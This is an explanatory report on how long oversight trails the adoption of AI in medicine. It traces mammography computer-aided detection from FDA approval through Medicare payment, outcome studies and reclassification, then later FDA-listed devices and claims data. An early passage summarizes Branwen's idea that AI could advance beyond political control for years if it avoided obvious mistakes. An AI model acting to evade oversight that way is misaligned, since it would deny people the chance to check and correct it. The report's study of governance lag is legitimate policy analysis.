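# How far oversight trails the use of AI in medicine, and what that suggests about governing general-purpose AI

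## How a lag between use and oversight is measured, and why forecasters want it

Regulatory lag is the time between a new technology coming into wide use and the arrival of a check on it from a legislature, a regulator, a professional body or an independent researcher. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) want an estimate of this lag because much of their reasoning depends on it. If checks usually arrive within a few months, governments can watch what AI does and then respond, but if they usually take ten years, an AI system that transforms an industry in five will have done so before the first rule takes effect.

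Medicine is a useful place to study this lag because few other uses of AI are as well documented. American radiologists have had detection software since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, approved a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Hospitals have since adopted many more such tools, and regulators, insurers and survey-takers have left dated public records. Forecasters can use the medical cases as a reference class, a set of past cases that sets the starting probability of a forecast, for general-purpose AI. These are models usable for many tasks in any sector, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

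### How the idea reached AI forecasting

In June 2013 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen compiled notes on how quickly Western legislatures respond to new technical developments. Branwen distinguished two intervals that people often confuse. Regulatory delay is the time a workable technology waits for a permission it needs before it can spread. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming possible and the rules made in reaction to it. Software needed almost nobody's permission, so Branwen expected AI to face lag rather than delay.

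Existing research was not much help because economists had mostly studied industries that regulators already controlled, such as insurance and utilities. One 1979 study found that the period of price changes in car insurance was 11 months in American states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. This measures delay, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how long an unregulated technology will stay unregulated.

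Branwen estimated lags case by case. In the mid-1960s, phone hackers worked out how to make free calls by imitating the telephone network's control tones, and by 1971 Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak were selling a device that did this. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the mid-1980s, and the first large federal crackdown came around 1990. Branwen called this a lag of decades, though the time from 1971 to the Act was about fifteen years.

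High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, is a messier case. It became possible in 1998 and stayed marginal until about 2005. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halt trading for five minutes in certain large companies' shares when the price moves 10% within five minutes. The lag is twelve years if counted from 1998, about five years from 2005, or five weeks from the crash. Branwen thought the new rules did little about high-frequency trading itself, noted that Congress had passed nothing, and expected no significant regulation for years.

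From these cases Branwen inferred that political systems respond on roughly the timescale of election cycles, so AI could develop for half a decade or more without meaningful political control. The notes relate this to "takeoff", the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Even a five-year takeoff would effectively be fast, because it would end before political systems reacted. Branwen thought this most likely if the AI avoided obvious mistakes. That condition matters because the flash crash, an obvious mistake, led to a rule in five weeks.

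The inference rests on a few cases that one person picked, with no fixed rule for when a lag starts or ends. A reader of the notes added aviation, where 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 and the US Air Commerce Act of 1926. But hardly anyone flew in 1903, and the industry's leaders lobbied for the Act because they thought aviation could not grow without federal safety standards. Judging whether the medical record supports anything like Branwen's conclusion about AI first requires measuring the lags.

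Legal scholars had raised a similar worry. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the "pacing problem", in which technology accelerates while the law that should govern it does not. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described two causes. Legislators write statutes for a technology as it stands at the time, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise those statutes have become slower. In 1990, for instance, Congress tied a series of increasingly strict requirements for the states to one ozone limit, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. The agency changed the limit in 1997, and the requirements no longer made sense. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in animals, and it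 did not update the statute until 1996, decades after scientists had found evidence that at least half of all chemicals can cause cancer in animals at very high doses.

Marchant himself described such examples as anecdotal. Much of the other evidence in the chapter is the opinion of experts in nanotechnology, genetics and computing that the law was behind in their field. None of this gives the distribution of lags that a forecaster needs. The claim that law lags behind technology has nonetheless become standard. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) calls it "a classic pattern" and cites Marchant.

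Some writers doubt that the gap is a problem. An essay in The Bridge (2018), an online policy magazine, suggested that many advocates of innovation would see a "pacing benefit", since slow regulators leave room for useful products, though it accepted that some technologies need oversight. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that new technologies provoke fear and then legislation, which protects established firms and becomes outdated. The disagreement reflects the Collingridge dilemma, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses alongside the pacing problem. Governments can change a technology's course early on, before they know its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. A long lag is therefore not in itself evidence of failure. Marchant accepted this, and thought that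 detailed regulation of nanotechnology in 2011 would have been premature.

Some evidence also suggests that lags differ a great deal between technologies. According to *Accountability in AI* (2021), the European Union moved from widespread discussion of principles to proposed regulation about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. Because this comparison stops at the proposal, it provides little information about when rules become binding. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a new technology will have the same lag as an older one.

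More recent work on AI tries to build the lag directly into forecasts. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, models the delay before evaluators detect a risk, using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In Bova's simulations, evaluators who continue their usual practices on limited budgets face substantial detection lags. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that controls robots, recommends lag indicators and thresholds that would trigger a change in the rules. It also acknowledges that direct evidence on how far such robots have spread is limited, and the lag can't be calculated without a date for their use.

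### Subtracting two dates

In the medical cases, the lag is the date of an oversight event minus the adoption date, so it is negative when oversight came first. The adoption date is the date by which a stated share of hospitals, clinicians or users had begun using a tool. An oversight event is a dated act that constrains or checks the tool: an authorization, an independent evaluation, professional guidance, a binding rule or a duty to monitor.

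Branwen measured the lag from the date a technology became feasible, and the choice of starting point matters. Several driverless vehicles finished a desert race in 2005, and Nevada passed the first law on such cars in 2011, six years after they became feasible. The lag from public use is negative, because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2011.

Measuring the lag from use still requires choosing what level of use starts it and which oversight event ends it. Suppose a program warns nurses when a patient's kidneys may be failing. It is used by 10% of hospitals by January 2016 and 50% by January 2020, and three oversight events follow its launch.

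| Oversight event | Lag from 10% of hospitals (January 2016) | Lag from 50% of hospitals (January 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| First independent evaluation, January 2018 | 2 years | −2 years |
| Professional guidance, January 2021 | 5 years | 1 year |
| Binding rule in force, January 2025 | 9 years | 5 years |

A lag can't be interpreted unless it is reported with the share of hospitals using the product at the starting date and the event that counts as oversight. For the same product, a critic of the industry can correctly report that oversight trailed use by nine years, while the manufacturer can correctly report that independent researchers tested it two years before half of hospitals had it. Someone concerned about harm to large numbers of patients will want to measure from the date when 50% of hospitals had the product, while someone who thinks, as Collingridge did, that habits become difficult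 to change early on will want the 10% date.

A lag also doesn't measure how many users the oversight reaches. The coverage gap is the share of a tool's users who, at a given date, use it without a given check. Suppose 600 of 1,000 hospitals use the kidney program in 2022, and 240 of those 600 have done a local evaluation, meaning a test of its accuracy or bias on their own patients' data. The coverage gap for local evaluation is then 360 out of 600, or 60%. Dividing by all 1,000 hospitals would give 36%, which makes the same situation look much better.

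Oversight can trail use long after a rule exists. The essay in The Bridge cites Peter Marks, then a senior FDA official, as saying that the agency did not "have the bandwidth" to pursue all at once the hundreds of "rogue" clinics that were selling stem-cell treatments. The FDA already had authority over these clinics, so a lag measured only up to the date of the law would have appeared to be over.

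In open cases, the oversight event has not happened yet, so only a minimum lag is known. If, as of December 2026, no rule requires hospitals to evaluate the kidney program locally, the lag from the 50% date is at least six years and eleven months. High-frequency trading was an open case for Branwen in 2013, at least if the oversight event is an act of Congress.

Leaving out tools that still have no rule makes the average lag too short, because short lags finish first. Suppose three tools had lags of one, two and three years, and two others have waited six and eight years without a rule. The three finished cases average two years. All five average four years so far, and the final figure will be higher because the last two lags are still growing. Statisticians have methods for such data, developed largely for survival times in medical trials, and any estimate from the clinical cases has to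 use them.

### Who keeps the dates

Some medical AI tools are gated, meaning the manufacturer needs a regulator's authorization before sale. In the United States that regulator is the FDA, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* lists three routes to market. A 510(k) clearance requires the manufacturer to notify the agency and show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no such predecessor. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to the highest-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

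Most AI devices fall into the moderate-risk class and generally go through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Many have instead used De Novo because the FDA did not design its regulatory system for software that keeps learning, according to the law firm Cooley. When measuring the lag, a 510(k) clearance and an independent evaluation both count as oversight events, but the clearance is a weaker check because it establishes resemblance to an older product, often without a new trial in patients.

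A tool that needs authorization before sale cannot lawfully be sold without it, so its lag from use to authorization is almost necessarily negative. The informative lags run to later events, such as independent evaluation or monitoring in use. Before sale, the relevant interval is regulatory delay, and the wait does not always end with the FDA. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, decides separately whether to pay for a tool's use. Doctors bill for their services with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the American Medical Association maintains. A device without its own code can be legal to sell and still earn a hospital nothing extra for using it. Once a code exists, each bill that carries it records the date the tool was used, so billing data are one of the better sources for adoption dates.

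The FDA publishes its authorizations with their dates and keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. Entries on the list give the submission number, the device and the company. In one update, the FDA added 171 devices and warned that the list is not exhaustive.

For tools that need no authorization, the best evidence usually comes from surveys. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, has surveyed hospitals on information technology since 2008 with the federal health IT office (known as ONC or ASTP), which also sets certification standards for electronic health record software. The survey began as a count of hospitals with electronic records, and its annual questions now cover the adoption and use of AI (American Hospital Association, 2026).

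To work out when a technology was adopted, an analyst needs a dated share with a stated denominator. ASTP (2025) provides this, reporting that 66% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Predictive AI here means models that classify patients or give them a risk score, such as a warning of sepsis. The figures leave out hospitals that answered "do not know", and a hospital that cannot say whether it uses such a model is probably not checking one. Because the share was already 66% in 2023, half of these hospitals had adopted predictive AI before then, and an analyst needs another source to find the date.

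## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2020

Medicare's billing records provide the adoption dates that hospital surveys often leave out for mammography software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD is the longest complete case in medical AI, running from the first authorization through wide use and large outcome studies to changes in payment and regulation.

### What the FDA approved in 1998

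The first product was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of California. A laser scanner digitized mammogram films, and software searched the images for abnormalities. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a 2023 review of AI in breast imaging, one algorithm flagged calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set threshold, and another flagged masses with lines radiating from their centers. The developers had trained the system on only several hundred cases. Radiologists were supposed to read the films as usual first, then turn on the software's marks and recheck the original films for anything they had missed.

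R2 chose premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) record shows that the agency received the application on December 16, 1997, and approved it on June 26, 1998. R2 had been selling the system in Europe since the spring of 1997, so regulation delayed it in the United States by little more than a year. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reported that R2 hoped the FDA would hold its competitors to the same process and that some would be unable to afford it.

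The FDA based its approval of ImageChecker on the manufacturer's own clinical studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the unanimous endorsement of an outside advisory panel. The agency reasoned that for every 80 cancers found by screening, radiologists missed another 20, about half of which had visible signs they had overlooked. According to studies cited in Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, radiologists using the software would find almost 88 of every 100 cancers instead of about 80.

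This evidence showed that the software could mark cancers that radiologists had missed. It was much weaker evidence of what radiologists would do with the marks in ordinary screening, where only about five women in a thousand have cancer and nearly all the marks are false alarms. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the panel that the system could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review, the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported in *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. That estimate does not show how many of the extra women would have cancer. Edward Sickles, who ran breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the software was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

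The FDA did ask for more data, and in February 1999 it approved the protocol for a post-approval study, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*, a copy of the agency's entry. R2's multicenter study, with more than 1,000 confirmed cancers from 13 sites, appeared in *Radiology* in May 2000, nearly two years after the product went on sale (AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) carried the company's announcement).

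### Medicare's payment and the spread of the software

The system cost $179,500, and Medicare at first paid clinics nothing extra for using it. Three years after approval, about 10% of American mammography facilities had adopted CAD, and radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms.

In 2000, Congress passed a law requiring Medicare to cover the software. Coverage began in 2001, and in 2002 the agency that runs Medicare raised the payment. By 2003 it was $19.13 per mammogram, enough to recover the software's list price after about 9,400 Medicare patients, leaving aside running costs. In a 2010 review, Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who led several studies of the software, examined how this happened. According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, which reported on the review, manufacturers considered Medicare coverage critical to early sales and lobbied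 Congress for it. Members of Congress may also have feared appearing to deny women an advance in cancer screening. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and had no body of its own to weigh the medical evidence.

Use then grew quickly. No single source covers every year, and the samples differ. The figures for 2001 and 2003 come from Fenton's 2010 review, and the 2006 figure comes from his later study, which NEJM Journal Watch summarized. Vijay Rao's team at Thomas Jefferson University counted the Medicare bills for 2004 to 2008. Ridley reported those counts in *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* (2010) and *Survey finds widespread acceptance of mammography CAD*. The 2012 figure comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammography registries.

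| Year | Screening mammograms read with the software | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89 |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89 |
| 2004 | 39% | Medicare, fee-for-service |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Medicare enrollees aged 67 to 89 |
| 2007 | almost 67% | Medicare, fee-for-service |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare, fee-for-service |
| 2012 | 83% | Consortium facilities, digital mammograms with CAD |

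Linear interpolation between the 2004 and 2006 figures puts majority use in mid-2005. This estimate is for Medicare patients, and adoption may have been slightly different for younger women.

The timing suggests that payment drove adoption, since the software was legal to sell for three years before 2001 and hardly spread. But the timing isn't proof, because clinics were also replacing film with digital machines, which made the software easier to use. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), by Rao's team, reports from billing data that private offices used CAD on 81% of screening mammograms in 2008, compared with 70% at hospitals. The team thought private radiologists might see the fee, by then $16.50, as a way to raise revenue, or might simply have more control over their own budgets.

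### Two large studies of how well it worked

Between 2001 and 2006, researchers published several studies of the software in ordinary clinics, but most had too few patients, or followed them too briefly, to measure how many cancers radiologists missed. In 2005, the year use of the software reached half of Medicare screening mammograms, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, said it needed more information before drawing conclusions about the software.

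Fenton's team published the first large outcome study in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2007. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire from 1998 to 2002. Seven facilities began using the software during those years, and all seven used the ImageChecker. The team compared results at these seven before and after they adopted it, and compared mammograms read with and without the software across all 43, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities.

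Constance Lehman, then at the University of Washington, led the second study, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in September 2015. Her team used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The radiologists had used CAD on about four fifths of the mammograms.

Both teams measured sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whose mammograms radiologists read as positive) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whose mammograms they read as negative). A recall is a positive reading that brings the woman back for more tests.

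| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

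Fenton's team found that computer-aided detection lowered specificity, raised recalls by almost a third and raised biopsies by about a fifth. These changes were statistically significant, but the number of cancers found barely changed. The team estimated that clinics would recall 157 women and biopsy 15 of them for each additional cancer found. That cancer might well be ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that often grows slowly or not at all. One co-author, Carl D'Orsi, was a paid adviser to R2 and held shares in it, so hostility to the product is unlikely to explain the result.

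The 2007 study gave much weaker evidence on whether the software helped radiologists find cancer. Only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with it, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, which includes the 88% expected from the manufacturer's studies. Fenton's team acknowledged this and estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software, to answer the question.

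Lehman's study came close to that size, though with an uneven split. On its adjusted figures, the most favorable end of the 95% interval is a gain in sensitivity of about one percentage point, far short of the eight described in the 1998 reports. Among 107 radiologists who had read mammograms under both conditions, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it, though Lehman's team warned that this subgroup analysis needed caution. One possible reason for the lower sensitivity is that radiologists relax when the software leaves an area unmarked. In a 2006 experiment by Stephen Taplin's group, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it.

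The two studies differ on harm. The extra recalls found in 2007 did not appear in Lehman's data, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks, or because film and digital systems behaved differently. Between the two studies, Fenton's team analyzed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states and again found lower specificity with the software and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer, Yee (2011) reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*.

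### What the software's defenders replied

Defenders of CAD thought the early studies had tested an immature tool. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued that CAD would become increasingly important, but that its designers had problems to fix first. The radiologist Robyn Birdwell argued in 2009 that the weight of the evidence supported CAD.

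The best evidence for the software came from sequential reading, in which a radiologist records one judgment before seeing the software's marks and another after. The first of these studies, from 2001, followed 12,860 patients at a community breast center. Supporters concluded from such studies that the software could raise sensitivity by about 20%. An advantage of this design is that it compares two readings of the same mammogram, whereas Fenton and Lehman had to compare different women. But a radiologist who knows that the software will follow may read less carefully the first time, which would exaggerate the gain.

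Pooling the studies gave a result between those of the two camps. Karla Kerlikowske, a San Francisco researcher and later one of Lehman's co-authors, wrote that screening 100,000 women with CAD would lead to 50 additional cancers found, 1,190 additional false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. That is about 24 false alarms per additional cancer, a ratio some women would accept. Fenton had estimated 157 recalls per additional cancer. Much of the argument was about which ratio held in ordinary clinics.

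Lehman's data are the most persuasive evidence on whether CAD helps a single radiologist, though they do not come from a randomized trial. Radiologists may have used the software on harder cases, which would make it look worse than it was. The team adjusted for age, breast density and time since the last mammogram, and still found no benefit after leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, which answers the objection that they were inexperienced with it. The one large randomized trial, in Europe, did not test this question, because it compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists reading without it.

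Clinics kept using CAD despite the negative studies. According to Radiology Business, 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. The researchers who gathered these figures had expected the studies to reduce its use.

### How regulators and payers responded

The FDA discussed the software with its radiology panel in March 2008 and November 2009, and in 2012 it issued two guidance documents. A note by the law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) describes them. One recommended ways for manufacturers to test the clinical performance of detection software. The other placed programs that look for lung nodules and colon polyps on CT scans in class II, the FDA's moderate-risk class, while mammography software stayed in class III, the highest-risk class.

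In an editorial alongside Lehman's study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported. Medicare's fee had already fallen to about $7 per mammogram, but many private insurers paid more than $20, and Lehman's team estimated total American spending at over $400 million a year. The separate fee ended in January 2017, when the billing codes for mammography began to cover the exam with or without the software, so clinics no longer earned more by running CAD. Clinics could still use it, and it is unclear how far the studies prompted the change.

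In April 2015, five months before Lehman's study appeared, the FDA gave notice that it might lower the software's risk class. It proposed the change in June 2018 and made it final on January 22, 2020 in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). The change let manufacturers of new mammography software use the 510(k) process, an easier route to market. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency's stated reason was that the class III products seemed about as safe as similar software already in class II.

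The order came with conditions, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces on its page *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*. A manufacturer must show that its product improves radiologists' performance in the intended patients. It can do so with a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of images, without showing results from ordinary clinics. Studies on prepared images had also helped the ImageChecker win approval in 1998.

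### The four intervals

Three of the five dates are fairly firm: approval in June 1998, Medicare coverage from 2001, and the end of the separate fee in January 2017. The mid-2005 date for majority use is interpolated. The date when the evidence became adequate is a judgment, and the two longest intervals depend on it.

| Interval | If the evidence was adequate in 2007 | If the evidence was adequate in 2015 |
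|---|---|---|
| Approval to payment | about 3 years | about 3 years |
| Payment to majority use | about 4 years | about 4 years |
| Majority use to adequate evidence | about 2 years | about 10 years |
| Adequate evidence to end of separate payment | about 10 years | about 1 year |

Adequate evidence on whether the software helps find cancer, the question that mattered most to patients, is better dated to 2015, because the 2007 study could not rule out the promised benefit. On that dating, the longest delay was the ten years between majority use and adequate evidence. If a sharp rise in biopsies with no visible gain should have been enough for Medicare, the better date is 2007, and the longest delay was the roughly ten years payers then took to act. Choosing the 2011 study, which was larger than either of the others, would split the time almost evenly between the two delays.

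The separate fee for the software ended about eleven and a half years after majority use, and its risk class changed about fourteen and a half years after. The longer interval should not count as a lag in oversight, because the 2020 order relaxed the requirements for new products. The first check, the FDA's approval, came seven years before majority use. For most of the period that followed, clinics were using software that regulators had authorized and insurers were paying for, without good evidence that it helped.

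## Authorized AI devices, payment codes and actual use, 2014 to 2026

Gated tools come into use after FDA authorization, but analysts have more trouble measuring how long hospitals and doctors then take to adopt them. They could track the use of mammography software because Medicare paid a separate fee for it until 2017. Most newer devices have never had a separate fee, but since 2018 a small number of AI tools have had billing codes, and insurance claims show how often doctors bill for them.

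### The FDA's list

The FDA lists authorized products on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, which it updated on September 4, 2026, according to its log of device announcements, *CDRH New* (2026). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list that month. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, gives the same total for the September 4 version in its guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and dates the latest authorization to June 29.

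The FDA authorized 42 AI devices from 1995 through 2015, counted by decision date. It authorized 65 in 2018, 114 in 2020, 235 in 2024, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 devices. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI.

The 510(k) route, which rests on similarity to an earlier product, accounts for 1,553 devices, or 96%. Another 40 went through De Novo classification and 21 through premarket approval. Once a device wins De Novo classification, later 510(k) applicants can cite it as the earlier product. A single novel device can therefore open an easier path for dozens of similar ones, which is part of the reason the list could grow so fast.

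The FDA's list is incomplete partly because staff identify devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in device classifications and the public summaries of authorizations, so they can miss a product whose summary doesn't mention AI. They also add devices late. In October 2023 the list had 691 entries, but the September 2026 version contains 807 devices that the FDA had authorized by that same day in 2023, so the earlier version had left out at least 116, about one in seven. Late additions also help explain why totals for the end of 2025 differ. Mesko's figure from the previous year was 1,451, IntuitionLabs found 1,433 decisions dated through December 2025 in the newer version, and a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counted 1,430.

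An error of this size matters little for the general trend, but more for anyone using the latest months to judge whether growth is slowing, because those months will be the least complete. The list also has no sales data. According to AuntMinnie, 502 of the 740 companies in the study had only one authorized device, and some of those companies may have few customers or none.

### How a device gets paid for

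After authorization, a company seeking payment in the United States usually wants a temporary billing code, a permanent billing code, or a Medicare add-on payment for hospital patients.

The American Medical Association (AMA) issues the first two. Its temporary codes, called Category III, are for emerging services and let the association and insurers collect data on how often doctors use a service and what happens to patients. Permanent codes, called Category I, require stronger clinical evidence. The AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* adds that neither kind of code guarantees payment.

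*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the AMA reviews a temporary code after five years and replaces it with a permanent one if the service qualifies. The temporary code is meant to show widespread use before insurers commit to paying. This is difficult for manufacturers because clinics have little reason to use a tool widely before anyone pays for it. Temporary codes also generally have no national Medicare price. Instead, each of Medicare's regional contractors sets its own, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*.

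For each admitted patient, Medicare pays the hospital a fixed sum that depends mostly on the diagnosis, so a hospital that buys an expensive new tool earns no more for using it. Medicare's add-on payment for new technology covers part of the extra cost for a limited period, usually two or three years, while Medicare gathers the data to adjust the fixed sum. The add-on applies only to Medicare inpatients.

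### Three devices from authorization to payment

HeartFlow, a California company, sells an analysis of coronary CT scans. Its software builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries that supply the heart and calculates fractional flow reserve, a measure of how well blood gets past a narrowing. Cardiologists otherwise measure this by threading a pressure wire into the artery. The FDA granted HeartFlow's De Novo request in November 2014.

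IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic photographs the back of the patient's eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist. The FDA authorized the software in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It works autonomously, so no doctor has to interpret the images.

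Viz.ai's software, authorized in February 2018, checks CT scans for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. It was the first in a category the FDA calls triage and notification software. By the FDA's definition, such software can move an urgent scan up the queue or notify a clinician, but provides no other finding from the image. The FDA published the formal order, *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), on January 22, 2020, the same day it lowered the risk class of mammography software.

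| Device | FDA authorization | Payment event | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow | November 26, 2014 | Temporary code, January 1, 2018 | 37 |
| HeartFlow | November 26, 2014 | Permanent code, January 1, 2024 | 109 |
| IDx-DR | April 11, 2018 | Permanent code, January 1, 2021 | 33 |
| Viz.ai | February 13, 2018 | Medicare add-on payment, October 1, 2020 | 32 |

The delay to a first payment route was about three years in each case. HeartFlow then took six more years to move from a temporary code to a permanent one. IDx-DR went straight to a permanent code, so a long period on a temporary code is not inevitable.

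Published sources disagree about some of these dates. Wu and colleagues date HeartFlow's first FDA approval to 2019, which cannot be right if doctors were billing Medicare for the test in 2018. They are probably referring to a later version of the software. They also date IDx-DR's approval to January 12, 2018, which appears to be when the company applied. Using that date would lengthen the delay from 33 months to 36. Manatt dates the coronary codes to June 2018, which would lengthen HeartFlow's first delay to about 42 months, but its own monthly counts of AI claims begin in January 2018. None of these differences changes the rough figure of three years.

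AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs. The comparison with the three devices above isn't exact, because nearly all of the 2025 devices went through 510(k) and those three did not. But IDx-DR got through De Novo review in about three months and then waited 33 months for its payment code, so the AMA and Medicare accounted for far more of its regulatory delay than the FDA did.

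Payment can also remain unreliable after a code takes effect. Wu and colleagues report that Medicare set a national rate of $930.34 for the HeartFlow test in doctors' offices only in November 2021, almost four years after the code took effect. In 2023, Manatt still listed the coronary codes among those that regional contractors priced. For the eye test, Medicare's national rate was $45.36. Delays measured to the date of the code are therefore minimum estimates of how long a company waited for reliable income.

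### What insurance claims show about use

Wu and colleagues published the first attempt to measure the use of medical AI through billing codes. They searched 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023, mostly from commercial health plans, and estimated that these were about 40% of all American claims. They identified codes for AI by searching code descriptions for AI terms and reading insurers' policy documents. They excluded codes created before 2015 and codes that doctors also use for non-AI products.

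Doctors could bill for 16 AI procedures at a time when the FDA had authorized over 500 devices. Coronary analysis had 67,306 claims, diabetic eye testing had 15,097, plaque analysis on heart scans had 4,459, and liver imaging had 2,428. None of the other 12 had reached 1,000 claims, and two had none. However, the median procedure had been billable for only about a year. These counts are now dated but remain a useful baseline.

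Three later studies, all ending in 2023, give annual figures. Joshua Liao's team at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center studied radiologists' claims to traditional Medicare, as Morton reported in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. Manatt, a law and consulting firm, counted claims from all of Medicare, including the private Medicare Advantage plans. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), from the same Texas group, examined the records of 15,994,063 commercially insured adults.

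| Study | Whose claims | AI services in 2018 | AI services in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao's team (Morton) | Radiologists, traditional Medicare | 1,507 submitted, 424 paid | 53,586 submitted, 17,014 paid |
| Manatt | All Medicare, including private plans | 4,135 | 157,956 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Commercially insured adults | 335 | 6,939 |

Use grew at least twentyfold in each study, from a very low base. Most of it was one kind of coronary test, whose codes accounted for 91% of the AI services that Medicare paid radiologists for and 75% of those in the commercial data. Zhang and colleagues found that doctors had used any of the listed AI software for only 8,272 of 16 million patients, or about one in 1,900.

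The Medicare growth for 2023 needs some caution because one trial may account for more than a third of that year's patients. Manatt saw a spike in the third quarter and suggested that a Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads electrocardiograms might explain it. The billing code for that software took effect in January 2023, and almost 40,000 Medicare patients had the test within the year, compared with 104,769 who received any AI-enabled service in 2023. State figures are consistent with this explanation, since Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic has its headquarters, had nearly 13,000 recipients per million Medicare enrollees, while Vermont had 136.

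Payment also became less reliable as claims increased. Liao's team found that Medicare paid 47% of the 83,392 services that radiologists submitted over the six years, and 32% of those submitted in 2023. Subtracting the first and last years from the totals gives a payment rate of about 78% for 2019 to 2022. Most refusals therefore came in 2023, when radiologists submitted nearly twice as many services as in the previous four years combined. The data did not show why Medicare refused these claims, but a plausible reason is that doctors began billing for newer services that regional contractors had not yet agreed to cover.

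None of the four studies gives an adoption date, because they count services or patients but not the people eligible for the test. In mammography the denominator was obvious because the software could be run on every screening mammogram. Most of Zhang's 16 million patients had no reason to have a coronary CT scan, so "one in 1,900" is a poor measure of how many eligible patients got the test.

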